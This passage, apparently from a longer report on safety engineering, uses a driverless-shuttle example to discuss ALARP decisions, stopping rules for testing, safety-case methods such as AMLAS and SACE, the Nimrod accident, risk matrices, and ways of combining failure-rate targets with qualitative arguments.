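Menon and colleagues include a complete change of design among the measures that an ALARP argument should rule out. The law does not require a search for other designs that would leave the risk unchanged. Nobody can examine every possible design, so people choose a limited number from experience and may miss the best one. The search is most useful early, because changing a finished system usually costs more.

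Retraining is an attractive alternative to redesign because it leaves the hardware unchanged, but it can introduce errors as well as fix them. For example, an old detector might miss 10 of 100,000 pedestrians in a test, and the retrained one might miss 6. If the old detector had detected 3 of those 6, retraining corrected 7 errors and introduced 3. The new version misses fewer pedestrians overall, but it could still be more dangerous if the 7 were waiting at bus stops and the 3 were stepping into the road.

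Engineers call such new errors regressions, and some have been large. When Dong and colleagues tried adversarial training, it made a wheeled robot's detector much less precise and nearly doubled the ordinary test error on photographs. A software update can also cause a regression in a whole vehicle, as when Waymo cars began to drive past stopped school buses.

Developers can catch many regressions by running the old and new versions on the same cases and examining every case where the new version does worse. The benefit in the ALARP calculation should be the harm prevented by correcting errors minus the harm caused by new ones. However, this comparison covers only situations in the test collection. If retraining has made the detector worse at recognising people in snow and the collection contains no snow, the calculated benefit will be too high.

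### When tests stop finding anything new

Developers often treat a long run of tests without new problems as a sign that they can stop testing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a version of this reasoning in safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models, where a developer calls a system safe because tests at deployment found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they do not crash in tests.

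A slowdown in findings is especially misleading when failures are rare and varied. Suppose the shuttle has 10 common faults that each appear once in 1,000 miles, and 1,000 rare ones that each appear once in 10 million miles. At first the testers find a new fault about every 100 miles. After 100,000 miles they have almost certainly found all the common faults, and they find a new one only about every 10,000 miles. The rate of discovery has fallen by 99%, but about 990 of the 1,000 rare faults remain. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would encounter them about 10,000 times a year.

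In this example, a million more miles of testing would find fewer than 100 of the remaining faults. That might be too few to justify more testing, but it doesn't mean that little risk remains. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't lead to this mistake because it depends on how often new types still appear, not on how much the rate has fallen.

*Making an ALARP Decision of Sufficient Testing* (Malekzadeh and Bate, 2014) gives an algorithm for deciding when to stop testing. It applies to computers that must respond in time, such as a brake controller, where the aim of testing is to find each task's longest response time. When the longest observed time has not risen for 100 checks in a row, the algorithm compares the spread of response times so far with the spread at half that amount of testing. If the two are almost identical, the task has converged. Testing stops once every task has converged.

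In one simulated experiment, the rule stopped after 432 units of testing. For a high-priority task, the longest time seen by then was within 1% of the longest in the whole simulation. For a low-priority task, it was 8% below the longest, which took about nine times as much testing to appear. Malekzadeh and Bate present this as a rare case and consider the result reasonable, given the extra testing needed.

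The simulation was also simple enough for them to calculate the true worst case. For three of 20 tasks in one set, the longest time observed in a run of about a week was about a third below the true worst case. They explain that the worst case is extremely unlikely to occur in practice. But if a task's deadline fell between the two times, testing could converge on the false conclusion that the task always met it. Malekzadeh and Bate (2015), in *Influential Nuisance Factors on a Decision of Sufficient Testing*, later investigated which conditions make the rule much less reliable.

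A stopping rule can instead require enough evidence to meet a target. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) considered software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To be 99% confident that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000, testers need 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software fails, its developers must correct the fault before testing resumes. Repeating the original test after the fix would be too lenient, because even poor software would eventually pass by luck.

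They therefore calculated how the total requirement grows with each failure. They also considered a different target, a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 emergencies correctly.

| Failures so far | Total tests needed for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total tests needed for 46 further successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |

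If the first failure comes in test 1,000, the testers need another 5,635 successes to meet the failure-rate target. If it comes in test 4,602, they need only 2,033 more. Under the other target, they need at least 4,627 more, however late the failure came. Littlewood and Wright prefer that target because a failure always makes the next required run of successes longer, and because the target concerns how the software will perform in service.

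Littlewood and Wright's rules give no credit for corrections, since the corrected fault may have caused only a tiny share of failures. But the rules also assume that a correction never makes the software worse, which is especially doubtful for a retrained detector. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model leaves out bad corrections, which could increase the failure rate without limit. The rules also treat tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) removed the need for that assumption by including the assessor's doubts about it in the calculation.

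Searches for dangerous driving scenarios also need a stopping rule. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) simulates another car cutting in front of an automated one, varying its distance, speed and lane-change time, and divides the possible combinations into a grid. The search stops once it has tested at least one scenario in 80% of the cells and a model trained on some of the results reaches a score of 0.9 when predicting the others. The score passed 0.9 several times while the search was still inadequate, so the coverage requirement was necessary.

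Dangerous scenarios could still lie in the untested fifth of the grid or between the tested points. One of the study's mathematical test problems had hazards in only about 0.004% of the search space. The researchers set a fixed limit of 30,000 samples for that problem because it included no driving behaviour for the predictive model to learn. Sampling 30,000 points at random would have a 29% chance of missing the hazards completely.

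Dangerous scenarios can also form separate clusters. According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), developers whose search misses a whole cluster can no longer argue that they have tested every critical case. They may need to repeat the search from different starting points. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes actual practice as worse, because developers often cover scenarios unsystematically and wrongly discard critical ones.

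Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on searches for critical scenarios. They consider it most important to know what share of a system's weaknesses and triggering conditions a search has found, but this is difficult to measure directly. They think the ALARP principle should determine when to stop, and that better risk estimates would help to apply it. The decision to stop testing therefore depends partly on the risk estimate that the testing was supposed to provide.

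A convergence rule is still useful for deciding when to change methods. If simulations of cars cutting in have stopped producing new problems, testers can move on to pedestrians or to real roads. Malekzadeh and Bate leave open whether a different testing method would reveal more.

### Little precedent, falling costs and growing fleets

Menon and colleagues note that adequate good practice may not exist for new technologies. Without it, operators of driverless shuttles have to rely more on calculation, although their calculations are less reliable than those for established machines.

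Operators can still borrow some established precautions, such as an independent backup brake, and learn from accidents. After the Tempe crash, for example, any developer should know not to discard an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. But such lessons usually come from particular failures, and a different design may fail in other ways.

Falling prices can make a correct refusal out of date. If the price of the £20 million sensor halved every two years, it would drop below the £3 million limit after about five and a half years. An operator who refuses a measure because of its cost should therefore set a date for reconsidering it.

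The size of the fleet matters most for software. Sensors for twice as many shuttles cost about twice as much and prevent about twice as many collisions, so fleet size doesn't change whether the rule requires them. Software can cost nearly the same however many vehicles use it. At 10⁻⁹ collisions per mile, an operator whose fleet drives 100 million miles a year could refuse a £20 million software improvement that halved collisions. If the fleet drove 700 million miles a year, the rule would require spending up to £21 million, so the operator would have to adopt the improvement. A company whose fleets drive 100 million miles a year in each of seven cities could wrongly reject the improvement by calculating separately for each city.

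### Very large harms

A single shuttle can injure only a few people at a time, but a faulty update can affect every vehicle at once. Imagine a fault that would kill 1,000 people across a very large fleet. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death and a disproportion factor of 10, the most the operator must spend to eliminate the risk for ten years is:

- £226,400 if the fault has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of occurring each year
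- £22.6 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000

A £5 million precaution would be optional in the first case and compulsory in the second. Experience could not show which probability was right, because even at 1 in 10,000 a year there would be a 99% chance of no such event in a century.

Analysts can also give extra weight to accidents that kill many people. Miller cites guidance that multiplies the value of each life by up to ten for every tenfold increase in the number of deaths. For 1,000 deaths, that could multiply the value by 1,000 and raise the lower limit from £226,400 to £226 million, so the choice of weighting would matter more than any test result.

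Great uncertainty raises the spending limit but does not necessarily remove it. Miller goes further and argues that once the uncertainty exceeds a factor of ten, the worst possibilities dominate the average and make every proposed measure compulsory. They often do dominate the average. If the operator is 90% sure of the lower probability but gives the higher one a 10% chance, the average is 11 times the lower figure. But the limit is then about £2.5 million, so the operator could still refuse the £5 million precaution.

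HSE partly allows for such uncertainty by using higher disproportion factors for higher risks. Engineers can also limit the harm directly. If the operator installs each update on 1% of its vehicles first and monitors them before continuing, a fault that appears quickly cannot affect the whole fleet. The operator can justify this cheap precaution without knowing how likely a faulty update is.

### Judging ALARP without prediction

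Miller, a safety engineer, wants operators to judge ALARP in this way generally. He thinks predicted probabilities for rare accidents are guesswork and that courts should not accept them. Instead of presenting a calculation, the operator would argue that it has identified the foreseeable hazards, eliminated or contained them where practicable, and shown that each protection works in the situations where it is needed. The operator would also have to show that the protections are independent. It could reject a measure only if the cost were greatly disproportionate on grounds a court would recognise.

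Analysts add detail only where necessary. They use good practice for common hazards and methods such as HAZOP and fault trees for groups of related causes. Where gaps remain, they work through individual scenarios. Miller objects to assigning a protection an average failure probability because the protection may always work in some scenarios and never in others. Once analysts treat its failures as random, they may stop looking for the scenarios in which it always fails.

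He reports using such arguments for 20 years, including to reject expensive measures. One was a proposal to shut down offshore gas platforms whenever their fire-fighting systems failed. The analysis found that these systems could not stop a fire from escalating, and that maintaining them exposed technicians to the risks of helicopter flights. Another was to add radar to warn of approaching ships. He argued that dividing responsibility for detection and response between two groups would weaken accountability without providing independent protection.

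For the shuttle, this approach would avoid the dispute over whether the brake fails in 10% or 1% of the cases the detector misses. Rain can impair both protections, so the operator could not count them as independent in wet weather. The operator would have to add a protection that works in rain, slow the shuttle down or suspend the service.

The evidence for the method is limited. Miller reviewed 13 major accidents and concluded that prediction would not have helped in any of them and would have been a disadvantage in most. But he made these judgements with hindsight, and a list of accidents leaves out any that quantitative analysis helped to prevent. He counted prediction as a disadvantage at Three Mile Island, although the Reactor Safety Study had identified weaknesses that led to that accident.

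Some of his reasoning also depends on unstated probabilities. For example, he would let analysts dismiss an explosion as unforeseeable if it required a large pipe break, an unlikely wind and a random failure of the shutdown system. This assumes that the combination is rare enough to ignore, and other experts may disagree with that judgement just as they disagree about numerical probabilities.

The approach works best when the answer is obvious. Miller gives the example of burying a nuclear power station deep enough to make it safe, which most people would agree is grossly disproportionate. The shuttle's sensor is a harder case. If slowing down in the rain would protect pedestrians almost as well, the operator has a good argument for not spending £20 million. Otherwise, the operator still has to decide whether £20 million is too much, which depends on roughly how many people the sensor would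 save.

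## Qualitative safety arguments and the case for them

Miller's argument for slowing the shuttle down in the rain gives reasons to think a design is safe enough without calculating a collision rate. A safety case organises such reasons for a whole system. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, the 1974 Flixborough factory explosion and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. Companies now write safety cases in many industries, including rail, aviation, nuclear power and medical devices.

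### Building an argument

A safety case starts with a claim. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The developers then identify the exact pump design, refer to the user's guide for what counts as routine use, and define "adequately safe" as having every hazard reduced as low as reasonably practicable. Next they choose a strategy for splitting the claim into smaller ones. Here they split it by hazard, with one sub-claim each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They keep splitting until evidence, such as a test report, can support each sub-claim directly.

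The evidence in a qualitative safety argument makes a claim more probable but does not prove it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of this kind of argument in the 1950s, including rebuttals, circumstances in which the claim might be untrue. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses a different shape for each kind of element.

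Part of a safety case for the shuttle might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk of the shuttle hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low |
| Context | Four mapped streets, daylight, speeds up to 20 mph; no more than 10⁻⁸ collisions per mile |
| Strategy | Argue separately about detecting pedestrians, stopping when detection fails, and staying within the operating domain |
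| Sub-claim A | The detector misses no more than about 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians for whom the shuttle has to brake |
| Evidence for A | 10 misses in a test on 100,000 pictures |
| Assumption behind A | The pictures show the same mix of people and light as the route |
| Sub-claim B | The backup brake stops the shuttle in at least 9 in 10 of the cases the detector misses |
| Evidence for B | Brake tests in dry weather and heavy rain |
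| Sub-claim C | The shuttle leaves service when conditions fall outside the operating domain |
| Evidence for C | Tests of the weather sensors and of the procedure for withdrawing the shuttle |

A reviewer might object that only 1 in 10 test pictures shows a pedestrian in low sun, while 4 in 10 pedestrians on the winter route are in low sun. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for a British defence laboratory, call this kind of doubt a "defeater". This one undercuts sub-claim A, because the test result, even if correct, no longer supports it. When the developers reweight the results for the winter route, they get a miss rate of 1 in 3,000, which rebuts the claim.

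The developers could keep the shuttle off the road whenever the sun is low and add this restriction to the context. They can calculate the sun's position for any date and time, so the restriction does not depend on a learned component. In even light, the detector missed 2 of 90,000 pedestrians. If the pictures represent the route in other respects, this gives 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 14,000. Sub-claim A would then have good support, but the shuttle would have a shorter timetable in winter. To run the shuttle in low sun, the developers would have to improve the detector and then test it on about 30,000 low-sun encounters without a miss.

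Hawkins recommends that the main argument contain only matters that directly affect a hazard. Reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the training of the people who labelled the pictures, belong in a separate confidence argument. Claims about how staff run the system, such as when they withdraw the shuttle in a storm, belong in an operational argument. When a single argument mixes all of this together, readers struggle to find the main reasons the system should be safe.

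### Methods for learned components and whole systems

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety argument about a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its six stages with a stop-sign detector. Each stage produces part of the argument while the developers are still building the component.

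| Stage | What the developers justify | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's safety requirements, given the vehicle and its surroundings | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames; locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | The translation of these into measurable targets for the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, light and damage to the sign |
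| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Remove German signs that British roads do not have; add synthetic pictures of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method | Log each decision; choose the candidate with the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | The model's performance on data its developers have not used | Independent testers add difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
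| 6. Deployment | That the model still works in the vehicle | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer; monitor it in use |

The figures in the first stage come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. The developers first decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, for example by comparing it with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs it will pass, how many frames will show each sign, and how far from the sign it must start braking. A qualitative argument can therefore contain many numbers, along with the reasons for choosing them.

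Errors can arise when developers translate one requirement into another. If testers apply the 95% requirement to all frames together, a detector could pass even if it missed every frame of one sign in 20. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors, so a score of 0.90 alone does not show that the detector meets all three safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues expect the developers to justify the threshold, and AMLAS requires them to do so in writing. A reviewer can then challenge the justification, but it may still be wrong.

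Completeness is also hard to achieve. The example varies six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how damaged it is. With three or four settings for each, there are 1,728 combinations, and the developers need pictures of every combination that can occur. Even then, the list may leave out a feature that matters, such as a sticker on the sign.

Teams have applied AMLAS to systems that recommend sepsis treatment, make emergency stops for pedestrians and send wildfire alerts. Clinical use of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed. For example, the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. These projects show that teams can use the method, but not that it reduces accidents. AMLAS mainly covers components trained on labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues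 say it is still an open question how to set precise safety metrics and justify the required properties of the data.

A second York method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole system in eight phases, which McDermid and colleagues describe. The shuttle's developers would:

1. define where the shuttle operates and what it does there
2. identify hazardous scenarios
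3. write a "safe operating concept", which describes how the shuttle should stay safe, for example by giving way to ambulances
4. derive safety requirements from that concept
5. show that the design meets them, using AMLAS for the learned components and conventional methods for the rest
6. trace the effects of individual failures, such as a misclassified pedestrian
7. plan for conditions outside the operating domain
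8. check the result through testing and simulation

The developers repeat these phases as the design changes. They also restart from the first phase when the surroundings change, because the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a retirement home than in a factory.

UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, sets objectives for a safety case and lets developers choose how to show they have met them. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, this approach is increasingly common for new technologies. Developers can use the York methods to build an argument, which assessors can then check against UL 4600, including its long lists of topics the argument should address. For example, if the shuttle's safety case omits a listed topic, an assessor can ask why.

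### What an argument can add to a number

The shuttle's original figure of 10⁻⁹ collisions per mile was based on the assumption that the detector and the backup brake fail independently, which nobody could tell from the figure alone. In a safety case, the developers would have to state and support this assumption, and a reviewer could then ask whether heavy rain might make both fail at once.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, argue that all statistical evidence about learned components depends on assumptions. Developers can measure failures only on a sample, so they need reasons to believe that the sample represents actual use and that they are measuring the right properties.

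Burton and Herd use the economist Sheila Dow's scale of uncertainty. Its two lower levels cover chance in the world and the limits of the data, which analysts can express as variances and confidence intervals. The next level is doubt about whether the evidence covers everything relevant. The highest level they use is doubt about whether the analysts understand how the system and its surroundings work. Ten times as many test pictures would narrow the confidence interval for the shuttle's miss rate, but would not reveal that the developers had forgotten about people in wheelchairs.

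Burton and Herd apply this to a pedestrian detector. Engineers can describe a pedestrian only in words, so they may overlook relevant characteristics of people or the surroundings. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, restricting where it operates, and checking the description against observations from use. They also recommend extra tests of any software meant to recognise unfamiliar scenes, because such scenes are rare and hard to define.

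They conclude that a safety case for a learned component needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative argument. They think a convincing case may be possible if either the system or its surroundings and task are well understood. If neither is, they consider a convincing case inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. Waymo's good injury record on busy city streets does not refute this, because most of it dates from after the cars entered service and so does not show that Waymo could have made a convincing case beforehand.

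A safety argument can also include evidence that is not expressed as a frequency. Suppose the shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². It needs about 18 metres to stop from 20 mph but less than 6 metres from 10 mph, so a 10 mph limit lets it stop in time when it detects a pedestrian 6 metres ahead, however often this happens. Restricting the shuttle to streets without parked vans removes one of the places people step out from. A design review can show that the backup brake does not share a sensor, power supply or computer with the detector, although it cannot rule out a shared cause of failure such as rain.

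Formal proof can show that a program always has a stated property. For some learned components, tools can prove that fog below a certain density will not change how the component classifies a particular picture. The developers must then argue that the fog on the route stays below that density and resembles the fog in the mathematical model. Paterson and colleagues note that these tools cannot yet handle networks as large as those in many industrial applications. Proof is easier for a short conventional program, such as one that limits the shuttle's speed, but the proof does not cover physical faults such as a worn brake.

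Engineers can also justify some protections without knowing how often they will be needed. For example, they could make the shuttle stop for any solid object in its path, whether or not the detector recognises it as a person, and they would not have to estimate how often the detector misses people. This reasoning works best when a protection is cheap and has few side effects. If the shuttle also stopped for plastic bags, the engineers would need to know how often it did so and how many passengers fell as a result.

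### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recently completed safety case. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official inquiry's finding that the safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers".

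Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could reach hot pipes. The Ministry of Defence had left the work entirely to the manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

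Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But the fleet had a history of fuel leaks, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had begun to use them more heavily. The safety case should have made people check whether the old record still applied. Instead, according to Haddon-Cave, it gave them a false sense of security.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Some gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Others were written by consultants who had never seen the aircraft. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. He also saw GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned that complexity can give false comfort. The inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard several of the same criticisms. *Probative Blindness* examines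 other historical cases in which safety work failed to correct people's mistaken beliefs about safety.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted the armed forces to write short "risk cases" themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The shuttle's mechanics, for example, might know how often mud covers its cameras. Hawkins quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can hide danger, but not how often this happens or whether a different kind of analysis would have done better.

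### Confirmation bias and the search for doubts

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, is a prominent critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People arguing for a conclusion tend to look for evidence for it and ignore evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

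In a 2014 message to a system safety mailing list, Leveson argued that developers avoid confirmation bias when regulators require a specific process, because the developers do not choose what information to provide. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to the same list, disagreed. Its writer knew companies that submitted the same arguments for the same equipment under both process-based and safety-case regulation, and saw no systematic bias among safety-case assessors. The writer did see a bias caused by a rule in IEC 61508, whose requirements for reusing software as "proven in use" seemed weak.

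That is only one person's experience, but a fixed process does leave room for bias. In the ammonia exercise, the teams chose different pipe lengths and failure rates from the same documents, and a team that wanted a low figure could have picked the values that gave one. Required steps can still help. For instance, a rule that every developer must publish its results for low sun would stop a developer from leaving them out. But regulators can write such rules only for dangers they already know about.

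Leveson also seemed to suggest that companies prefer safety cases for commercial reasons. In a review of her 2011 paper, Wilkinson replied that the safety case requirements were neither cheap nor easy to meet and gave companies much more responsibility.

Hawkins accepts the criticism about bias and proposes to change how developers write safety cases. After splitting a claim into sub-claims, developers would look for reasons the argument might fail before splitting it further. They would begin during design, when an objection can still change the system. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute a claim. They held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. For the shuttle, one team could argue that the detector is unsafe and receive credit for every valid objection.

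Independent reviewers can also find weaknesses that the authors overlooked, as long as they examine the argument itself. Haddon-Cave cites the York engineer Tim Kelly, who warned that the skills needed to challenge a safety case are too often missing. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the defence ministry's equipment organisation, the Nimrod inquiry led Britain to create the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. But expert reviewers can disagree, as they did about the Hungarian plant, and they can miss the same weaknesses the authors missed.

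### Rating scales and risk matrices

Safety cases often rely on hazard lists that analysts have ranked with a risk matrix. The analyst gives each hazard a likelihood level and a severity level, then looks up or calculates a rating. This method can rank hazards in the wrong order, even though it seems to avoid precise estimates.

Suppose an analyst scores likelihood as 1 for events that happen less than once in ten years, 2 for events that happen up to once a year, and 3 for more frequent events. The analyst scores severity as 1 for harm valued below £100,000, 2 for harm up to £1 million, and 3 for anything greater, then multiplies the two scores to get the rating.

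| Hazard | Events per year | Harm per event | Rating | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls during braking | 0.11 | £110,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | £12,100 |
| Slow collisions | 0.9 | £900,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | £810,000 |
| Fast collisions | 0.09 | £5 million | 1 × 3 = 3 | £450,000 |

Slow collisions cause 67 times as much expected harm as falls but have the same rating. Fast collisions cause 37 times as much but have a lower rating than falls. An operator who dealt with the highest ratings first might spend money on handrails to prevent falls before working to prevent deaths from collisions.

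Ratings also depend on how the analyst divides the hazards. If the analyst split slow collisions into ten equally common scenarios, each would happen 0.09 times a year and have a rating of only 2, although the total risk would be the same. This matters for autonomous systems because analysts often have to examine these systems' hazards scenario by scenario.

People also interpret the words in verbal scales, such as "occasional", differently, as the ammonia teams did with "catastrophic rupture". Narrower bands reduce these errors but require more precise estimates, so a matrix with enough bands is almost a quantitative analysis. An analyst who already has frequencies, even rough ones, loses information by converting them to scores. A structured argument can avoid this loss by stating each estimate and its range.

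### Evidence that safety cases work

Researchers have rarely tested whether safety cases make systems safer. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, describes the evidence for the method's value as poor. All three work at York, and two helped to develop AMLAS, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

The main study that Habli and colleagues found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. It identified seven claims about safety cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and improve the allocation of responsibility. Practitioners were often positive, but Habli and colleagues point out that safety cases might only seem valuable to engineers. They describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They also found few reports of engineers reusing argument patterns, which researchers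 had designed for reuse.

Habli and colleagues list the lack of controlled studies as one obstacle to better evidence. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay to do the safety work on one system twice. Systems also differ too much for comparisons between projects to show much. Most other safety activities, including quantitative risk analysis, have the same problem.

Habli and colleagues think researchers should ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, such as detailed standards that developers must follow. A safety case costs money that a company could spend on other safety work, so it could do harm even if its argument is correct. They suggest observing engineers at work to learn how safety cases influence decisions. If safety cases help mainly because writing the argument makes engineers understand their system better, software that writes it for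 them could remove the benefit.

Researchers could also run smaller experiments on reviewers. They could plant errors in several safety cases, give some reviewers a structured argument and others an ordinary report with the same evidence, and count the errors each group found. This would test the claim that safety cases expose weak assumptions, but it would not show whether they prevent accidents.

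### Requirements that need a number

Strigini objects to the advice to stop inventing probabilities and invest instead in hazard analysis, good design and testing. He considers this work necessary, but points out that some requirements are inherently quantitative, such as a limit on the number of extra deaths a system may cause each year, and someone still has to check whether the work is likely to meet them.

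Suppose two shuttles follow the same standards and have the same types of protection, but one kills one pedestrian per billion miles and the other kills one per 100 million miles. Human drivers kill about one pedestrian per 390 million miles. Only the first shuttle meets a requirement to kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers, yet a list of good practices would be the same for both.

Strigini considers different sensors and separate safety monitors essential, but says it is hard to determine how much they reduce risk. Each fails in particular situations, and engineers do not know all these situations, how often they occur or how much they overlap. An argument that a second sensor makes the shuttle safer may be correct without showing that the shuttle is safe enough.

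This is a strong objection to relying on qualitative argument alone, but it does not apply to a safety case that gives evidence for a quantitative claim, such as the limit of 10⁻⁸ collisions per mile in the shuttle example. Strigini's own statistical methods also depend on arguments, including the reasons for the assessors' initial confidence. If a vehicle continues to learn in service, assessors must also argue that the learning does not weaken its safety monitors. Some researchers calculate a numerical confidence for the whole argument, although a NASA report found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results.

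Developers can also check claims during operation that they could not fully support beforehand. Burton and Herd propose starting with tight restrictions and relaxing them as observations confirm the assumptions. If observations contradicted an assumption, the operator would restrict the system or take it out of service until the developers had a new argument. For example, if the shuttle's logs showed that mud covered its cameras more often than assumed, the operator could reduce its speed while the developers tested a better cleaning system.

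Paterson and colleagues distinguish between monitoring the component and monitoring the requirements. Software in the shuttle might check that the detector still performs as required and switch to a backup if it does not. People would also have to check whether the requirements were still right. If a school opened on the route and children started crossing there, the detector might still meet its old target while the shuttle became more dangerous.

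Keeping a safety case up to date is harder when another company controls the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers of large language models can change them without notice, so the version in use may not be the one in the safety case. If the shuttle used such a model to interpret road signs, its operator would need a contract that kept the version fixed, or tests that ran before every change took effect.

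## Combining figures and arguments in deployment decisions

An autonomous shuttle's safety case can include a figure such as 10⁻⁸ collisions per mile, but someone has to decide whether the figure and the argument behind it justify putting the shuttle on the road. Researchers have proposed formal ways to combine the two, but companies and regulators rely more on committees and expert assessors.

### Two lines of argument

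*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) divides the safety case for a learned component into two lines of argument. The first is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The second is that the component meets a numerical target, which developers might derive from positive risk balance or the natural-mortality limit.

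The risk target and the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") argument each make up for a weakness in the other. With only the ALARP argument, developers could justify a detector that misses 1 in 200 stop signs because nobody could reasonably build a better one, even if it was still too dangerous to use. With only a target, they could stop as soon as they met it, even if the next improvement was cheap. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a new warning about a danger so slight that people had always accepted it. Even an unreliable warning is better than none, so the target would be lenient and most of the pressure to improve would come from the ALARP argument.

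The lines also need different evidence. Developers find and remove faults while they build and tune a model, which supports the ALARP line but doesn't show how often the finished model fails. To estimate that rate, they need a final test on data they have not used before.

Safety cases usually count only test results towards the target failure rate and describe in words the protections that work during operation. Kläs and colleagues put both into one calculation. In their example, a component examines images from German roads and reports whether they show a stop sign. A dangerous failure occurs when it misses a sign without warning that it might be wrong. The target is a failure rate of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. To meet it on test results alone, the component could miss at most 148 signs in 100,000 test images.

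The full calculation is essentially:

dangerous failure rate ≤ (1 − *o*) × *f* × (1 − *d*) + *o* × (1 − *g*)

Here *f* is the highest miss rate consistent with the tests, and *d* is the share of misses that the component flags as doubtful. *o* is the share of use outside the intended conditions, and *g* is the share of that use that the component recognises as such. The formula assumes that the component misses every sign outside the intended conditions.

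| Evidence included, step by step | Highest miss rate the tests may allow |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions, such as in France or with redesigned signs | 0.15% |
| The component flags at least 30% of its misses | 0.21% |
| A satellite location check catches 99% of use outside Germany, which is half of all unintended use | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have the wrong label | 0.15% |

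Protections during operation therefore let developers use a less accurate model. Mislabelled images require a more accurate one, assuming that every wrong label hides a missed pedestrian. On that assumption, if 1 in 1,000 of the shuttle's test pictures were mislabelled, no test, however large, could show that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. The shuttle's fault tree requires a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

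Some inputs still depend on judgement, such as the share of unintended use, which is based partly on expert opinion. Kläs and colleagues recommend software that recognises unfamiliar images, but doubt that developers should count it towards the target, because nobody has a representative collection of everything outside the intended conditions. Kläs and colleagues also count images rather than encounters with signs. Their figures are illustrative, and they had not yet tried the method on real applications.

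### A number for confidence in the argument

A safety case may support a figure and still be wrong. Some researchers therefore try to calculate how confident an assessor should be in the top claim, starting from confidence in the claims and evidence below it. One simple method takes an average. Suppose the shuttle's safety case covers 20 equally weighted hazards. The assessor is 95% confident that the developers have controlled each of 19 hazards, but only 5% confident about the last, collisions with pedestrians:

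(19 × 95% + 5%) / 20 = 90.5%

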